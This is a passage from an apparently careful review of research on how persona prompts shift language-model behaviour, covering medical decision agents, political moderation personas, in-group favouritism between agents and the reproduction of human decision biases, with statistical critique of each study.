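The card game results don't fit well with Cao and colleagues' reading of some of these shifts as human stereotypes, because no familiar prejudice about card players would produce them. Qwen3 did worst as a white person, falling from 61.7 to 37.9, and GPT-4o-mini did worst as a person from America. DeepSeek-V3 did much worse as a Christian and improved as a Jewish person, while GPT-4o-mini improved slightly as a Christian.

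Part of the loss may also come from the opening exchange used to assign a persona. The researchers began the conversation with "From now on, you are a" plus the role, followed by a scripted reply in which the assistant offers to help. The baseline had no such exchange, and the researchers did not include a neutral persona for comparison. The exchange could help explain why 17 of the 18 race and origin scores in the card game, across the three models, were below the baseline.

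The effects on household chores are small enough to be noise. Cao and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini did worse at chores when playing a man and better when playing a woman, in line with a stereotype about housework. The reported chore scores by race and origin are all even numbers, as they would be if there were 50 chores. In that case, the model completed about 23 as a man, 28 as a woman and 26 without a persona. The study shows that a sentence about identity can disturb an agent's play, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent acts on beliefs about the group.

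Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, isolated the persona better. They simulated a hospital department of seven agents that discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. They generated the agents' reports on each patient once and replayed them word for word in every run. They changed only the prompts of the chair, who makes the final decision, and the chair's deputy. The chair either had no persona or was consultative, autocratic or avoidant. These personas describe temperament and have no demographic content.

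| Chair | Operate now | All three runs of a case agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs were far more consistent from run to run, and some clinical systems treat that kind of consistency as a sign of reliability. The last column shows why it isn't one here. If a chair makes decision $i$ in a share $p_i$ of all runs, regardless of the patient, then three runs of a case agree with probability

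$$\sum_i p_i^3$$

The autocratic chair chose to operate now in 56 of 60 runs, so the chance that three runs would agree is $(56/60)^3 + (4/60)^3$, or 81%. Nearly all of its agreement came from making the same decision in almost every case. The chair without a persona was erratic, but it agreed with itself twice as often as chance predicts, so its decisions depended more on the case. Bai and colleagues describe the persona's effect as trading noise for bias. By bias they mean a shift away from the decisions of the chair without a persona, since they had no agreed set of correct decisions to compare with.

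One patient, a 75-year-old man, had a worsening gait, compression in the neck and signs of excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached a different conclusion in each of three runs. The autocratic chair ordered neck surgery in all three runs and never mentioned the fluid. The patient's real doctors also operated on the neck first, but his gait kept getting worse, and they later fitted a shunt to drain the fluid.

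The model may simply have been following instructions, because the autocratic prompt told the chair to decide quickly and the avoidant prompt told it to seek more evidence. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of prompts that described only the chair's character and did not mention treatment, tests or how to run the meeting. For example, the autocratic chair's self-esteem was "closely bound to being the authority who is right". These character descriptions alone still changed the model's medical decisions. The autocratic chair operated at once in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, which preserves 57% and 76% of the original effects respectively.

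The model took on the characters selectively. When the prompt described only the chair's character, the autocratic chair ignored no more warning signs than the chair without a persona, and all of its plans included a fallback. The avoidant chair rarely passed the decision to the family. Ignoring warning signs, omitting a fallback and leaving the decision to the family became common only when the prompt spelled out those behaviours. Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may be the reason, since each behaviour would breach a norm of clinical practice. If so, the Assistant's standards still constrain the role.

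### Predictable in one model, unreliable in the next

The main results come from DeepSeek V4-Pro. The effects also held when Bai and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra instead or reworded the rules, though they tested these changes on only ten of the cases, with one run each. Instructions that name actions should carry over to other models fairly well. A label such as "refugee" may carry over less well, because each model has to fill in what refugees are like and may do so differently.

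Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how well such effects carry over. Their measure picks up shifts too small to change an answer. For a question $q$ with options A and B and a persona prompt $P$, they compute the log odds

$$z(q,P) = \log p(A \mid q,P) - \log p(B \mid q,P)$$

They then change one attribute of the persona, such as its tolerance for risk, and take the difference between the two values of $z$. In an invented example, a risk-tolerant persona chooses A with a probability of 80% and a cautious one with 50%. The log odds are about 1.39 and 0, so the persona effect is about 1.39. If the risk-tolerant persona chose A with a probability of 95%, the effect would be about 2.94, although its most likely answer would still be A.

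Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model trained only to predict text and the same model after further training. They wanted to know whether a simple rule could predict the persona effects after further training from those before it. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. A more detailed rule uses a separate multiplier, which they call a gain, for each combination of attribute and type of task.

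They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The detailed rule predicted OLMo-3's answers significantly better, though its typical error was only slightly lower, at 1.010 in log odds compared with 1.054 for the other rule. The improvement was also significant for Qwen2.5. Persona effects in these models are regular enough to predict on new questions.

The gains did not transfer to other models. When the researchers applied the gains from one pair to another and adjusted only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but produced no significant benefit. The models do have something in common, because one model's effects had some value as a direct prediction of another's, though less than the target model's own effects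 from before its further training.

A likely reason is that further training strengthens some persona effects and weakens others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of further training amplified the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effects of gender shrank in all three types of task. This fits the differences between the two releases of ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023.

When Zhou and colleagues rephrased the prompt, newly fitted gains beat the reused ones in all six pairs they tested, even within the same models. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often did no harm. The old and new gains had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of their shared average, and removing that average lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63. Lutz and colleagues found that sensitivity to phrasing depends on the model. Phrasing significantly affected four of their five measures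 in OLMo-2 7B and none in a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Zhou and colleagues tested small models on forced-choice questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments, so larger models might be more alike. Until someone shows that they are, a persona test on one model with one wording is poor evidence of how the next release will behave.

### A kinder persona as a remedy

If a persona can add bias, a kind or honest one might remove some, and earlier research had found signs of this. *The Illusion of Debiasing*, from September 2026, reports a test of this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers described a person high or low on one of six personality traits, including honesty and agreeableness, told the model to act as that person, and measured social bias in three ways.

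On the BBQ scenes where the right answer is "unknown", none of the twelve personas consistently reduced bias. Without a persona, GPT-4o-mini had a bias score of zero for gender, race and sexual orientation but 70 out of 100 for physical appearance. High scores in particular categories persisted under the personas and often rose. When Llama played a person low in honesty, it scored 100 for both physical appearance and social class, which means every answer in those categories was a stereotyped error.

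The researchers also had the models continue sentences about members of different groups and scored the tone of the text. A persona that speaks more warmly of everyone will raise the average score without treating the groups more equally, so they checked whether each persona changed the average difference in tone between groups. Only a small minority of the 144 changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and about seven would be expected to be by chance alone. In GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, while high openness widened the gap between religious groups by 0.09.

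The paper's subtitle describes this as redistributing bias. That description fits the set of personas better than any single one, since the examples of narrower racial gaps and wider religious gaps mostly come from different personas. The stronger result is that the tone changed but the gaps between groups usually did not.

Personas changed the models' word associations least. The researchers had the models pair words for social groups with positive or negative words, and scored the results on a scale where 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype. Without a persona, the three models averaged 0.98, 1.00 and 0.93. These scores could hardly rise but could have fallen a long way, and most did not change under any persona. The prompts were short descriptions of a trait, and the researchers acknowledge that longer descriptions or fine-tuning might change the other two measures of bias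 more.

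## Party and group loyalty in judging content and facts

The physically disabled and religious personas tested in 2023 scored lower because the model treated such people as less able. A party identity such as "You are a Republican" gives the model a side to take, but doesn't suggest that the person is bad at reading posts or answering questions. The bias to look for here is in-group favouritism, treating members or claims of one's own group better than those of another.

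### Favour and hostility in the 2024 experiments

*I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 a party identity and measured the opinions it expressed. *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on GPT-4o. The prompt named a party and added a belief about government. The Republican persona wanted fewer services and more left to the free market, while the Democratic persona wanted more services. The model then rated six conservative and six liberal statements, 100 times each, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). One conservative statement was "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers."

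The researchers counted a rise in agreement with the persona's own side as in-group bias and a fall in agreement with the other side as out-group bias. The table gives the average rating without and with the identity.

| Model and identity | Own side's statements | Other side's statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as a Democrat | 2.15 → 1.94 | −1.52 → −2.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as a Republican | −1.52 → 0.19 | 2.15 → 0.36 |
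| GPT-4o as a Democrat | 2.43 → 2.84 | −1.53 → −2.54 |
| GPT-4o as a Republican | −1.53 → 0.90 | 2.43 → −0.54 |

In every row, the model moved further from the other side than towards its own. *Persona Setting Pitfall* concludes that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group favouritism.

Much of the difference arises because the scale limits how far ratings can move. Without an identity, GPT-4o already rated the Democratic statements at 2.43, so its agreement could rise by only 0.57. When it played a Democrat, its agreement with those statements rose by 72% of the possible amount, and its agreement with the Republican statements fell by 69%. When it played a Republican, its agreement with the Republican statements rose by 54% of the possible amount, and its agreement with the Democratic ones fell by 55%. Measured this way, favour and hostility in GPT-4o are about equal.

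*I Am Not Them* also reports that out-group bias was on average three times as large as in-group bias. That ratio comes from a separate test on individualism and collectivism in six languages, and it has the same problem. In English, an individualist persona raised GPT-3.5's agreement with individualist statements from 7.00 to 8.49 on a nine-point scale and lowered its agreement with collectivist ones from 7.37 to 3.41. The drop is much larger in points, but it covers 62% of the distance to the end of the scale, while the rise covers 75%.

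"Hostility" is also a strong word for what the political test measured, because the statements are about taxes, marijuana, abortion and similar matters, and someone can disagree with a Democratic policy without disliking Democrats. A second test by Dong and colleagues comes closer to measuring hostility, because it used hostile statements about men and about women. When GPT-4o played a man, it rejected the statements about men more firmly (−1.06 became −1.80) and those about women less firmly (−2.58 became −2.08). When it played a woman, it rejected both kinds slightly less firmly, whereas loyalty to women should have made it reject the statements about women more firmly.

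The Republican identity affected this test too, narrowing the gap between the two sets of ratings from 1.52 to 0.93, although its prompt did not mention gender. Dong and colleagues connect this with partisan sorting, the tendency of Americans' gender, race and religion to line up with their party. The party label evidently carries associations beyond the belief stated in the prompt. The belief still mattered a good deal, because the political shifts were much smaller when the researchers used only the party label or only the description.

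### Why a verdict can leak and an opinion can't

The opinions in these tests aren't leakage, however far they moved, because the prompt asked for them. But a moderation label is meant to apply the same rule to every post, whoever reads it, so a label that changes with the persona's loyalties can count as leakage.

The wording of the request also matters. When a model is asked "Would this person find the post hateful?", its answer can be an accurate prediction of that person's opinion. "Does this post break the rules?" calls for a verdict, even if the model answers both questions with "true" or "false". Using the predicted opinion as that verdict does harm when a platform judges posts.

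### Left and right personas as moderators

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested labels of this kind. They had each of six models answer the 62-statement Political Compass Test as each person in PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 synthetic one-line descriptions of people. The test places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, the researchers picked 100 extreme personas from each of the four quadrants, plus the 200 furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

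The model's own answers therefore determine a persona's ideology. Some descriptions are openly political, such as "A socialist advocate who argues that free trade perpetuates inequality and exploitation", but the published examples of the libertarian left include a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

The models then labelled three sets of material:

- 10,000 texts from a collection of hate speech and harmless posts, sorted by the group under attack
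- 458 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes set, for the three models that can read images
- 688 Reddit posts aimed at political groups, every one of them hateful according to the dataset's own labels

Personas hardly changed overall accuracy on the 10,000 texts. Averaged over the quadrant personas, it went from 77.4% to 78.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 80.8% to 81.3% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 78.0% to 78.3% in Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy did drop in one image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which fell from 63.8% to 57.3% on the memes and flagged fewer than 6% of them under every group of personas. Since this happened whatever the ideology, the drop looks like a general effect of the persona prompt.

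A model's accuracy can stay about the same across personas even when it flags different texts. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 31.5% of the texts as hate speech when it played authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% when it played libertarian-left ones. The left personas caught more of the real hate speech (83.5% against 73.8%) but also flagged more texts that weren't hate speech, so accuracy was similar, at 77.9% for the left personas and 78.9% for the right.

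To see whether personas with the same politics label posts alike, Civelli and colleagues compared them in pairs. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two personas give the same label to a share $p_o$ of the posts, and chance alone would produce a share $p_e$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two personas that match on 80% of posts, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6.

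In Llama-3.1-70B, agreement between personas on the general texts, measured by average kappa, was 0.878 within an ideological group and 0.840 between groups. On the political posts, it was 0.583 within groups and 0.414 between them. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B showed narrower gaps, with 0.836 within groups and 0.826 between them on the general texts, and 0.654 and 0.562 on the political posts. Ideology made more difference on the political posts, though even personas in the same group disagreed about many of them.

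The study's main result is about whom the posts attack. The table shows the percentage of the political posts each model flagged when playing left and right personas.

| Group under attack | Llama-3.1-8B, left / right | Qwen2.5-32B, left / right | Llama-3.1-70B, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 / 47.9 | 54.0 / 37.3 | 69.6 / 51.0 |
| Communists | 65.0 / 43.0 | 51.1 / 39.0 | 68.8 / 55.0 |
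| Democrats | 54.8 / 41.5 | 49.8 / 44.4 | 64.9 / 49.0 |
| Left-wingers | 60.5 / 42.0 | 48.4 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 41.4 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 / 42.5 | 44.1 / 50.4 | 63.1 / 75.9 |
| Republicans | 51.2 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 51.4 | 55.5 / 68.0 |
| Conservatives | 56.2 / 42.0 | 43.4 / 50.9 | 53.9 / 61.6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the left personas flagged more posts than the right personas whoever the target was, so they had a lower threshold for flagging. In the two larger models, each side's personas flagged more of the attacks on their own side than the opposing personas did. Every post in this set is officially labeled hateful, so each side was more accurate about attacks on itself and missed more of the attacks on its opponents.

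The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, may have a weak version of the same pattern. The odds of flagging a post, $p/(1-p)$ where $p$ is the share flagged, were 1.7 to 2.5 times as high for left personas as for right personas when the target was on the left, but only 1.5 to 1.8 times as high when it was on the right.

Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models take on an ideology more fully. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models in two families, and they acknowledge that the difference in architecture limits the comparison. Each model also had its own set of personas, chosen from its own questionnaire answers. If the 8B model sorted personas into left and right less sensibly, its two groups would behave less like political camps even if it took on each persona's ideology just as fully.

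A right persona may make a model more likely to detect attacks on Republicans, a left persona may make it less likely, or both. These would be different failings in a moderator, but the table can't distinguish them because it compares the camps only with each other, not with models without a persona.

The prompt also makes it hard to call any of this leakage. It told the model to "Embody the given persona", to reflect the person's likely values and biases, and to decide whether that person would consider the text hate speech. The model may only have been predicting a partisan's answer, as instructed. The prompt also described the model as an expert who follows "specific guidelines", but the template contains no guidelines. Giving the model a persona and then a written policy to apply would be a much better test of leakage, because a partisan difference in the labels would then go against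 the instructions. The experiment is a good reason not to put partisan personas in a moderation system, but it is weak evidence of leakage.

### A similar peer against a correct one

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, all well behind the frontier by then, on questions that had right answers. The prompt did not ask what the persona would think. Groups in this study were based on how much two people resemble each other, not on party.

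The researchers had a language model write six variations on each description of a synthetic American, ranging from "almost same" to "completely unrelated". The three most similar variations served as in-group peers and the other three as out-group peers. In the paper's example, the agent is a 35-year-old software engineer. The in-group peer is a data scientist who stresses analytical thinking, and the out-group peer is an artist who values intuition over technical analysis.

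The agent first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw the two peers' descriptions in random order, each with a bare statement such as "I believe the answer is (A) London", and had to give a final answer with no explanation. The researchers defined the gap between the peers as the in-group peer's intended similarity minus the out-group peer's, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.0.

In one condition both peers were wrong, with different wrong answers, so neither had the truth on its side. Lei and colleagues define a "Tribe Coefficient" as

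$$TC = P(\text{adopts the in-group peer's error}) - P(\text{adopts the out-group peer's error})$$

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, the coefficient for GPT-4o rose from 4.3 percentage points at the narrowest gap to 20.8 at the widest. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0 to 35.5.

In the other two conditions, one peer was right and the other wrong. The next table shows the agents' accuracy on MMLU-Pro at the widest gap.

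| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the out-group peer right | Only the in-group peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

When the out-group peer was right, GPT-4o was wrong 42% of the time. Loyalty can't explain all of those errors, because the model was also wrong 13% of the time when the in-group peer was right. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of loyalty's effect, since both conditions offer one right and one wrong answer and differ only in which peer gives each. That difference is 29 points for GPT-4o, 26 for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for Qwen3-8B. At the narrowest gap, it was one point for GPT-4o.

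The table supports Lei and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the out-group. A correct out-group peer added about five points to GPT-4o's accuracy and nothing to DeepSeek-V3's. They describe Qwen3-8B as less asymmetric, which is true only in that it also gained some accuracy from the out-group peer. Some of the other datasets show more extreme results, but from very few trials. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every percentage at the widest gap is a multiple of 1/23, so there were probably 23 trials.

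Identity had a smaller effect when the agent heard from only one peer. GPT-4o adopted a wrong MMLU-Pro answer 38.3% of the time from an in-group peer and 30.8% of the time from an out-group peer. Most of these errors therefore came from deferring to a confident statement, whichever group the peer belonged to. Disagreement between two peers probably magnifies the effect of identity, because the agent must choose between them and has only their descriptions to go on.

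When the researchers hid the peers' descriptions, the favouritism nearly disappeared. The descriptions therefore caused it, but this doesn't prove that loyalty was the reason. An agent playing a software engineer has some reason to expect a data scientist to do better than an artist on a technical question, and hiding the descriptions hides both the peers' expertise and their resemblance to the agent. The original descriptions cover many occupations, so some of the effect of expertise should average out, but the published averages don't show how much. A useful control would keep the same two peers and change the agent, for example to a painter. Loyalty would then favour the artist, while expertise would still favour the data scientist.

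GPT-4o showed more favouritism on harder subjects. Across the 57 subjects of the original MMLU, its accuracy and its Tribe Coefficient had a correlation of −0.70. Lei and colleagues compare this to people relying on mental shortcuts under strain. A simpler explanation is that a weak cue changes more answers when the model has no strong answer of its own. In groups of four peers, one wrong in-group peer misled GPT-4o more often than three wrong out-group peers did.

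Lei and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-4o, and all of them reduced the favouritism substantially. The most effective was an instruction to play the persona but judge facts objectively, whatever the agent had in common with a peer. Another had the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before it decided. The third had the agent imagine the views of a neutral logician and a sceptic.

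General instructions had much less effect in the 2023 exam study, where they conflicted with the instruction to stay in role. Here, nothing contradicted the instruction to be objective. Since one added instruction worked, favouring similar peers seems to have been mostly a default way of playing the role, which the model could drop on request, but it was still leakage.

### Trust between agents of different race and gender

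In *From Single to Societal*, presented at AAAI, a large AI conference, Li, Liu and Feng (2026) studied pairs of agents that could read each other's arguments. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 with personas that covered five genders and four races. They reused the persona prompt from *Bias Runs Deep* that tells the model to mirror the persona's abilities.

In one task, two agents worked together on 455 GPQA questions, with one starting from a correct solution and the other from a wrong one. In the other task, an agent tried to change its partner's mind about one of 854 debatable claims, such as one about whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. Because the researchers had collected the opening arguments beforehand, they could swap the personas without changing a word of those arguments.

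At first, only one agent had a persona. Its "trustworthiness" was how often the other agent, which had no persona, switched to its view. White personas scored 66.4% with GPT-4o in the persuasion task, at least 9.9 points below personas of any other race. Male personas scored 40.8% with Gemini, at least 3.8 points below those of any other gender. Averaged over models and tasks, the most and least trusted personas were 6.7 points apart.

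The trusting agent was not playing a role, so this is a bias of the ordinary Assistant towards the people it deals with. The lower salaries that models suggested to women and refugees also reflect a bias of the Assistant, but one against disadvantaged groups. *Persona Setting Pitfall* offers a possible explanation for the trust. Without an identity, GPT-4o rejected hostile statements about women much more firmly than hostile statements about men, and Dong and colleagues suspect that developers went too far in trying to remove bias. Such training could also make the model more reluctant to contradict a woman or a Black person than a White man, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

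When both agents had personas, they tended to give way more often to a partner with the same persona. This happened in every persuasion test. With Gemini, for example, agents of the same race persuaded each other 46.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% across all pairs. The effect was weak on the science questions. Agents with the same persona conformed 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points more often than average in four of the six comparisons and 5.7 points more often in one. In the sixth, Gemini agents of the same race conformed 2.5 points less often.

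This makes *Truth or Tribe* look like a worst case. Its agents saw a one-line claim and had to answer at once, while these agents read a worked solution and could write out their reasoning. The source seems to matter less when there is an argument to assess. The descriptions in *Truth or Tribe* also differed in occupation and outlook, not just race or gender, which may have given the model more cues to use.

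The effects persisted in longer discussions. After five rounds of persuasion with DeepSeek-V3, Black agents were 24 points more successful at persuading White agents than White agents were at persuading Black agents, up from 20 points in the first round. On the science questions, groups of agents adopted the women's answer 8% more often than the men's, on average over the three models. With GPT-4o, the final answers were 10% more accurate when the Black agents began with the correct solution than when the White agents did.

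### How far people show the same biases

Real partisans do favour their own side, so some of this could be accurate simulation. Li and colleagues compare the low trust in men and White people with research on the public's declining trust in elites. This is a loose comparison because most men and most White people are not elites, and distrust of politicians or managers is weak evidence of whether someone would accept a White stranger's answer to a chemistry problem. Their other comparison is somewhat closer, since advantaged groups are more trusting in surveys, and the agents playing men and White people were more willing to adopt a partner's answer in the problem-solving task. With Gemini, agents playing men did so 60.7% of the time, against an average of 56.3% for all genders.

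*Truth or Tribe* takes its design from the psychologist Henri Tajfel, whose experiments around 1970 found that people favour their own group even when the division is arbitrary. The agents' descriptions told the agent something about what each peer might know, so they were not arbitrary. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the models' favouritism matches people's.

The moderation study has no human comparison either. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 68.0% of the attacks on Republicans when playing a right-wing persona and 55.5% when playing a left-wing one. That gap might be larger or smaller than the one between real conservatives and real socialists. Committed partisans could label the same 688 posts to find out, which would take fairly little effort.

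The 2024 opinion tests contain one sign that GPT-4o exaggerated the bias. When playing a Democrat, it gave the six Democratic statements an average of 2.84 out of 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.38 over 600 answers. It strongly agreed nearly every time, on subjects as different as marijuana, counter-terrorism and corporate regulation, though tens of millions of Democrats surely disagree about some of these. The direction of the bias is probably right, but the model seems to have understated how much Democrats differ from one another.

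## Human decision biases reproduced on request

Most of the experiments on party loyalty had no human results to compare with the models' answers. Human results are plentiful for biases in decision-making, because psychologists have given people the same choice problems for decades. But a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of those experiments, so a model that gives the typical human answer may have the bias itself, or may only be reproducing what has been written about it.

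Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the current one. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, studied it with problems such as a choice between teaching jobs at two colleges. College A has more prestige, and College B offers a better chance of tenure, a permanent post. Some participants read that they teach at A and have an offer from B, others read the reverse, and a third group read that they have just graduated with offers from both. The colleges are the same in every version, so people without the bias would choose A equally often in each.

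In a companion study, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), the same researchers added three framing effects, in which the presentation of the options changes the choice:

- Risky-choice framing: with 100 people trapped in a tunnel, do you save 25 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone? Half the participants read the same plans described in deaths.
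- Attribute framing: do you take the bus to a nearby restaurant or to a slightly better one further away? The distances are in miles or in minutes.
- Goal framing: do you make a ten-mile trip by car or by public transport? Half the participants also see a note about carbon emissions.

### How closely the models matched people

For the status quo study, Pilli and Nallur recruited 1,256 people online and kept 1,100 after excluding those who failed a recall question, already knew the problem or used outside tools. Each person chatted with a bot and then faced one choice problem. The problems involved the two colleges, a road-safety budget to divide, or an inherited investment to keep or change.

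The chat before the problem was either simple or complex. The simple one consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant liked pop music. In the complex one, the bot described four musicians by reference to one another (the third "earns half the pay of the first artist") and told the participant to remember the details of the fourth. Participants rated the complex chat as much more demanding, averaging 3.28 against 1.97 for the simple one. The added load made no significant difference to status quo bias. The researchers had expected it to strengthen the bias, because people are thought to rely more on quick intuition when their working memory is busy.

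GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a smaller version of each, all since superseded, then simulated the participants. The models received each person's demographic details and the transcript up to the choice problem, and answered as that person.

GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices best, with a score of 0.685 out of 1. That is no better than always guessing the more popular option in each version of each problem, which would be right about 70% of the time by the published counts. When the researchers replaced the participants' side of the chat with random text, the predictions got only slightly worse. The model was evidently not working out how each participant would decide.

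For the group as a whole, the paper reports that the models "reproduced human biases with precision". Precision here means the share of biases in the simulation that also appeared in people. With the two milder of three prompts, GPT-4.1 was biased in four of six cases (three problems, each with two kinds of chat). People were biased in the same four, so its precision was 1.0. GPT-5 scored 0 and 0.5 with those prompts.

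This measure ignores how strong the bias is. On the college problem after a simple chat, the reported effect size was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1. The effect size is Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

A value of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large, and the maximum is $\pi$, about 3.14.

The reported effect sizes don't match the published counts of people's choices. After the simple chat, 74% of participants chose a moderate-risk company when they had inherited shares in it, and 22% chose it when they had inherited shares in a high-risk one. Those proportions give an $h$ of about 1.09, larger than the value for either of the other two problems after the same chat. The paper reports 0.09 and concludes that the investment problem produced no status quo bias.

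The formula does give 0.09 for a different pair of proportions, the 74% who kept the moderate-risk investment and the 78% who kept the high-risk one. Comparisons of this kind also reproduce the published values for the budget and the colleges. They measure which option people are more reluctant to give up, and would give zero if everybody always kept what they had.

A labelling error in the counts might explain the investment result but wouldn't explain the other two. If the counts are right, people showed status quo bias in all three problems, and GPT-4.1's agreement with them on the investment was spurious. GPT-4.1's own scores are also hard to interpret. If the researchers computed them the same way, a score of 2.78 on the college problem would mean that the model nearly always chose the same college regardless of where it worked, the opposite of status quo bias. The participants' data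 are public, so somebody could settle part of this quickly. Until then, the status quo results are poor evidence of how closely the models matched people.

### Naming the bias in the prompt

Both studies used three prompts that asked for increasingly human behaviour. The first read only "You are a participant in a research study." The second called the model a human participant and asked it to answer as naturally as in everyday life. The third instructed the model to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", named framing, status quo bias and anchoring as examples, and asked for intuitive and sometimes irrational judgments.

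The companion study reused the status quo data from the 1,100 participants, so it doesn't confirm those results independently. Its framing experiments had 548 new participants, and load did matter in those experiments. The table gives $h$ after the simple chat and after the complex one.

| Framing problem | People | GPT-4.1, "participant" | GPT-4.1, "human participant" | GPT-4.1, biases named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
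| Risky choice | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 | 1.25 → 2.30 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Attribute | 0.29 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.24 | 0.90 → 0.12 | 1.17 → 0.93 |
| Goal | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 2.09 → 1.82 | 0.35 → 0.74 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models reproduced the effect of load poorly unless the prompt named the biases. On the goal-framing problem, for example, load strengthened the bias in people but slightly weakened it in GPT-4.1 under both milder prompts. When the prompt named the biases, GPT-4.1's results came close to the human figures.

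The risky-choice problem does not fit the pattern well. Load affects people most on this problem, and both milder prompts also produced a significant increase, but the prompt that named the biases did not.

The overall evidence is weak as well. The researchers ranked the six problems by how much load changed the bias, then correlated the ranking for people with the ranking for each model. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.60 with either of the milder prompts and 0.77 when the prompt named the biases. With only six problems, even the higher correlation was only marginally significant (p = .07), and three of the six are the doubtful status quo problems. GPT-4.1 also had the highest correlation of seven models. GPT-5's correlations were negative under all three prompts.

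Where naming the bias did help, the model was probably predicting from a description of how people behave. Keeping track of four musicians strains a person's working memory, but a model has the whole transcript available when it answers, so it has no obvious need to fall back on intuition. The musicians were equally complicated under all three prompts, yet goal framing grew stronger after them only when the prompt asked for biased, intuitive answers. The milder prompts also already produced effects above 2, which left less room for an increase.

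The attribute-framing results also suggest that GPT-4.1 displayed the bias because the prompt described and asked for it, whether or not real participants had it. People showed no significant effect on that problem after either chat, but GPT-4.1 showed a strong one after both when told to be biased.

On the other two framing problems, though, the instruction to be highly susceptible made GPT-4.1 less biased. After the simple chat, for example, the risky-choice framing effect fell from 1.77 to 0.69. If the model amplified any bias it was told about, the effect would have grown. The prompt also asked for irrational judgments, which may have made the answers more erratic. Or the milder prompts may have already produced the textbook answer, which is more uniform than real people's answers.

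### Biases that appear without a role

In both studies, Pilli and Nallur also gave GPT-4.1 the choice problem with no role, demographics or earlier chat. It still gave biased answers, which a role can't have caused. But the tunnel problem is a version of one that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, and a model trained on many discussions of it may give the usual answer even when nobody asks it to answer as a person.

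Less familiar problems produce a different pattern. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 short management scenarios without a persona, five for each of six biases. The models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each scenario had a control version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model answered on a numbered scale with $n$ options. The bias score is

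$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers to the two versions and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, had the same direction as in people. Its average score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Framing had the opposite direction in every model, averaging −0.336. Three other biases also tended in the opposite direction in all seven models, though five scenarios were too few to establish this for each bias. Longer reasoning did not reliably make the biases smaller. Telling the models to repeat the numbers in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly in all five scenarios, but the effect was not quite significant (p = .057).

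This result differs sharply from GPT-4.1's on the tunnel problem. The same kind of bias was very strong in one study and reversed in the other. A model recognizing a famous problem would explain the difference, but so would differences between the models or in how the two studies measured the effect. Nobody has given the same model both sets of problems.

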